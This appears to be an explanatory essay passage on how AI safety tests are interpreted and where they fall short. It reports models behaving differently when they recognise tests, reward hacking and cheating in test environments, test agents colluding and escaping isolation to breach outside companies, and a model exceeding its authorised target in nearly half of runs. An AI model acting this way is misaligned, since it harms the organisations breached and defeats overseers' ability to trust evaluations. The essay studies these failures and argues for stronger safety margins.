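A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that awareness of being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. In June 2026, METR described "substantial situational awareness" in Sol and said the model reasoned about the test environment, but gave no rate.

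If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a random share r of them, then:

true rate of misbehaviour = observed rate ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose testers see misbehaviour in 4 percent of runs. If the model recognises 20.6 percent of tests, the true rate is about 5 percent, a minor correction. If it recognises 90 percent, the true rate is 40 percent. Testers don't know r, the share of tests the model recognises, because they can only count the cases in which it mentions its suspicion. If the observed rate is zero, the formula gives zero for any r below 1, so it can't correct the result for a model that passes every test.

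This makes good results hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol cheated, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models show much less of this behaviour, since they may have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether a model is cheating less or hiding it better, evaluators need to see inside the company's training and monitoring systems, which a short test before release doesn't allow.

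Evaluators have some evidence besides the score. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's written reasoning, and says it avoids training models on such text so that they are less likely to learn to hide their intentions in it. This makes the text more informative, but it may still omit some of what influences the model.

### When the testing itself did the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

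The tests were meant to measure ability, and their scores could have been perfectly accurate without preventing any of this. The harm came from a false assumption that the test environment was sealed. In the earlier formula for flawed arguments, that error belongs to the part of the risk that a published estimate omits.

More thorough testing can increase this danger. To bring out a model's full ability, testers give it more time and tools and turn off some safeguards, so an escape can do more damage. The test environment therefore needs its own safety margin, which would be useful whatever the model scored. It could include a second barrier between the agents and the internet, a limit on how many agents run together, and people or programs that can stop them.

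A partial warning came about two weeks before the attack, when METR reported that Sol had exploited bugs in test environments. The cheating made the estimate of Sol's time horizon less certain, but it was also the report's most relevant result on whether agents would stay inside a test.

OpenAI then turned the incident into a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permission. OpenAI says that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But even if a model passes 100 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, or 300 failures in 10,000 tasks. OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over the same problem of exceeding permission.

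Most published safety tests cover only predefined, known risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 tests and found that 170 were of this kind, while just two searched for entirely unforeseen behaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written policies of twelve developers, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A developer may do more than its policy promises.

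### What finer tests have found

Despite these gaps, detailed measurement has revealed dangers that a simple rule would miss. The best example is METR's analysis of Anthropic's pace, based on 11 weeks inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that test scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A rule that tightened protection only when a developer used more compute would have missed this acceleration.

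According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Adding newer, unreleased internal models made that argument hard to defend and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider with excellent tests of public models would have had precise results for the wrong set of models.

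The investigation also tested Anthropic's statement in August that its models were below the threshold for automated research. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3, which can't support a claim that the company was safely below the threshold. The later date of the estimate may explain some of the difference, but this closer measurement was still a reason for more protection.

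Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. For METR's report on Sol, OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR warned the public not to treat that evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Finer measurement also helped in the biology trial. The final results differed little between people with and without AI, but when Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, they found that more people with AI had completed 21 of them. A test that recorded only success or failure would have missed this progress. If newer models fix the mistakes at the remaining steps, final success could rise quickly, and developers now know which steps to check.

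Researchers are also improving the link between test scores and actual harm. Yu and colleagues recommend combining a model's failure rate with how often people make dangerous requests. Suppose two services each give a harmful answer to 1 in 100 dangerous requests, but 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous on the first service and 1 in 1,000 on the second. The first gives 1 harmful answer per million requests and the second gives 10, so the second may need more protection even though their test scores are identical.

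For biology, the link between test results and real-world risk still depends on judgement. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a repeat of the wet-lab trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers. New evidence can justify that, but people also converge when they copy each other, so closer agreement alone is a poor reason to reduce a safety margin.

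### Evidence that would justify a smaller margin

A developer could make a good case for a smaller margin if a model stayed below the danger point after realistic allowances for all these errors. Suppose the danger point is again 160 hours and a model's measured horizon is 2 hours. Suppose too that sampling error could make the true figure three times as high, and that a different scoring method and better tools after release could each triple the result.

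The sampling and scoring errors may raise or lower the result. If they are independent, their squares add on a logarithmic scale, which gives a combined factor of about 4.7 instead of 9. Better tools only raise the result, so the developer should apply their factor of 3 in full. The total allowance is then 3 × 4.7, or about 14, which gives an adjusted horizon of 28 hours, well below 160. A model measured at 12 hours would have an adjusted horizon of about 170 hours and would need the stronger safeguards.

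The factors of three are only illustrations, but a developer could base them on its past models. It could compare each model's score at release with the best score anyone got from that model over the following year. If 1 model in 20 improved more than fivefold, a factor of five would be a reasonable allowance. An independent evaluator should keep this record and report the results under each defensible way of scoring. Sol would fail that check because its estimates vary too widely, from 11 to more than 270 hours.

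For dangers from misuse, the developer would also need to show that skilled testers with better access than likely attackers had tried to misuse the model and failed. For a model that might act against its instructions, a low score is little evidence of safety unless evaluators can show that the model didn't recognise the tests. Nobody can yet show this reliably, so the case for cutting the margin is much weaker here than for misuse.

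The evidence should also match the protection that the developer wants to remove. A convincing biology trial could justify a less strict biology filter, which would help scientists whose harmless questions the filter blocks. The trial would not justify weaker isolation of agents during tests or less monitoring, because those also protect against failures that a biology trial can't detect.

These conditions are easiest to meet for older models. After a year of public use, many people have tried to misuse a model, other companies have built tools for it, and evaluators have had time for a long trial. As with rockets, this operating experience is better evidence for a smaller margin than a precise estimate made beforehand. The newest models have the least operating experience, and METR's intervals have also become widest for them.
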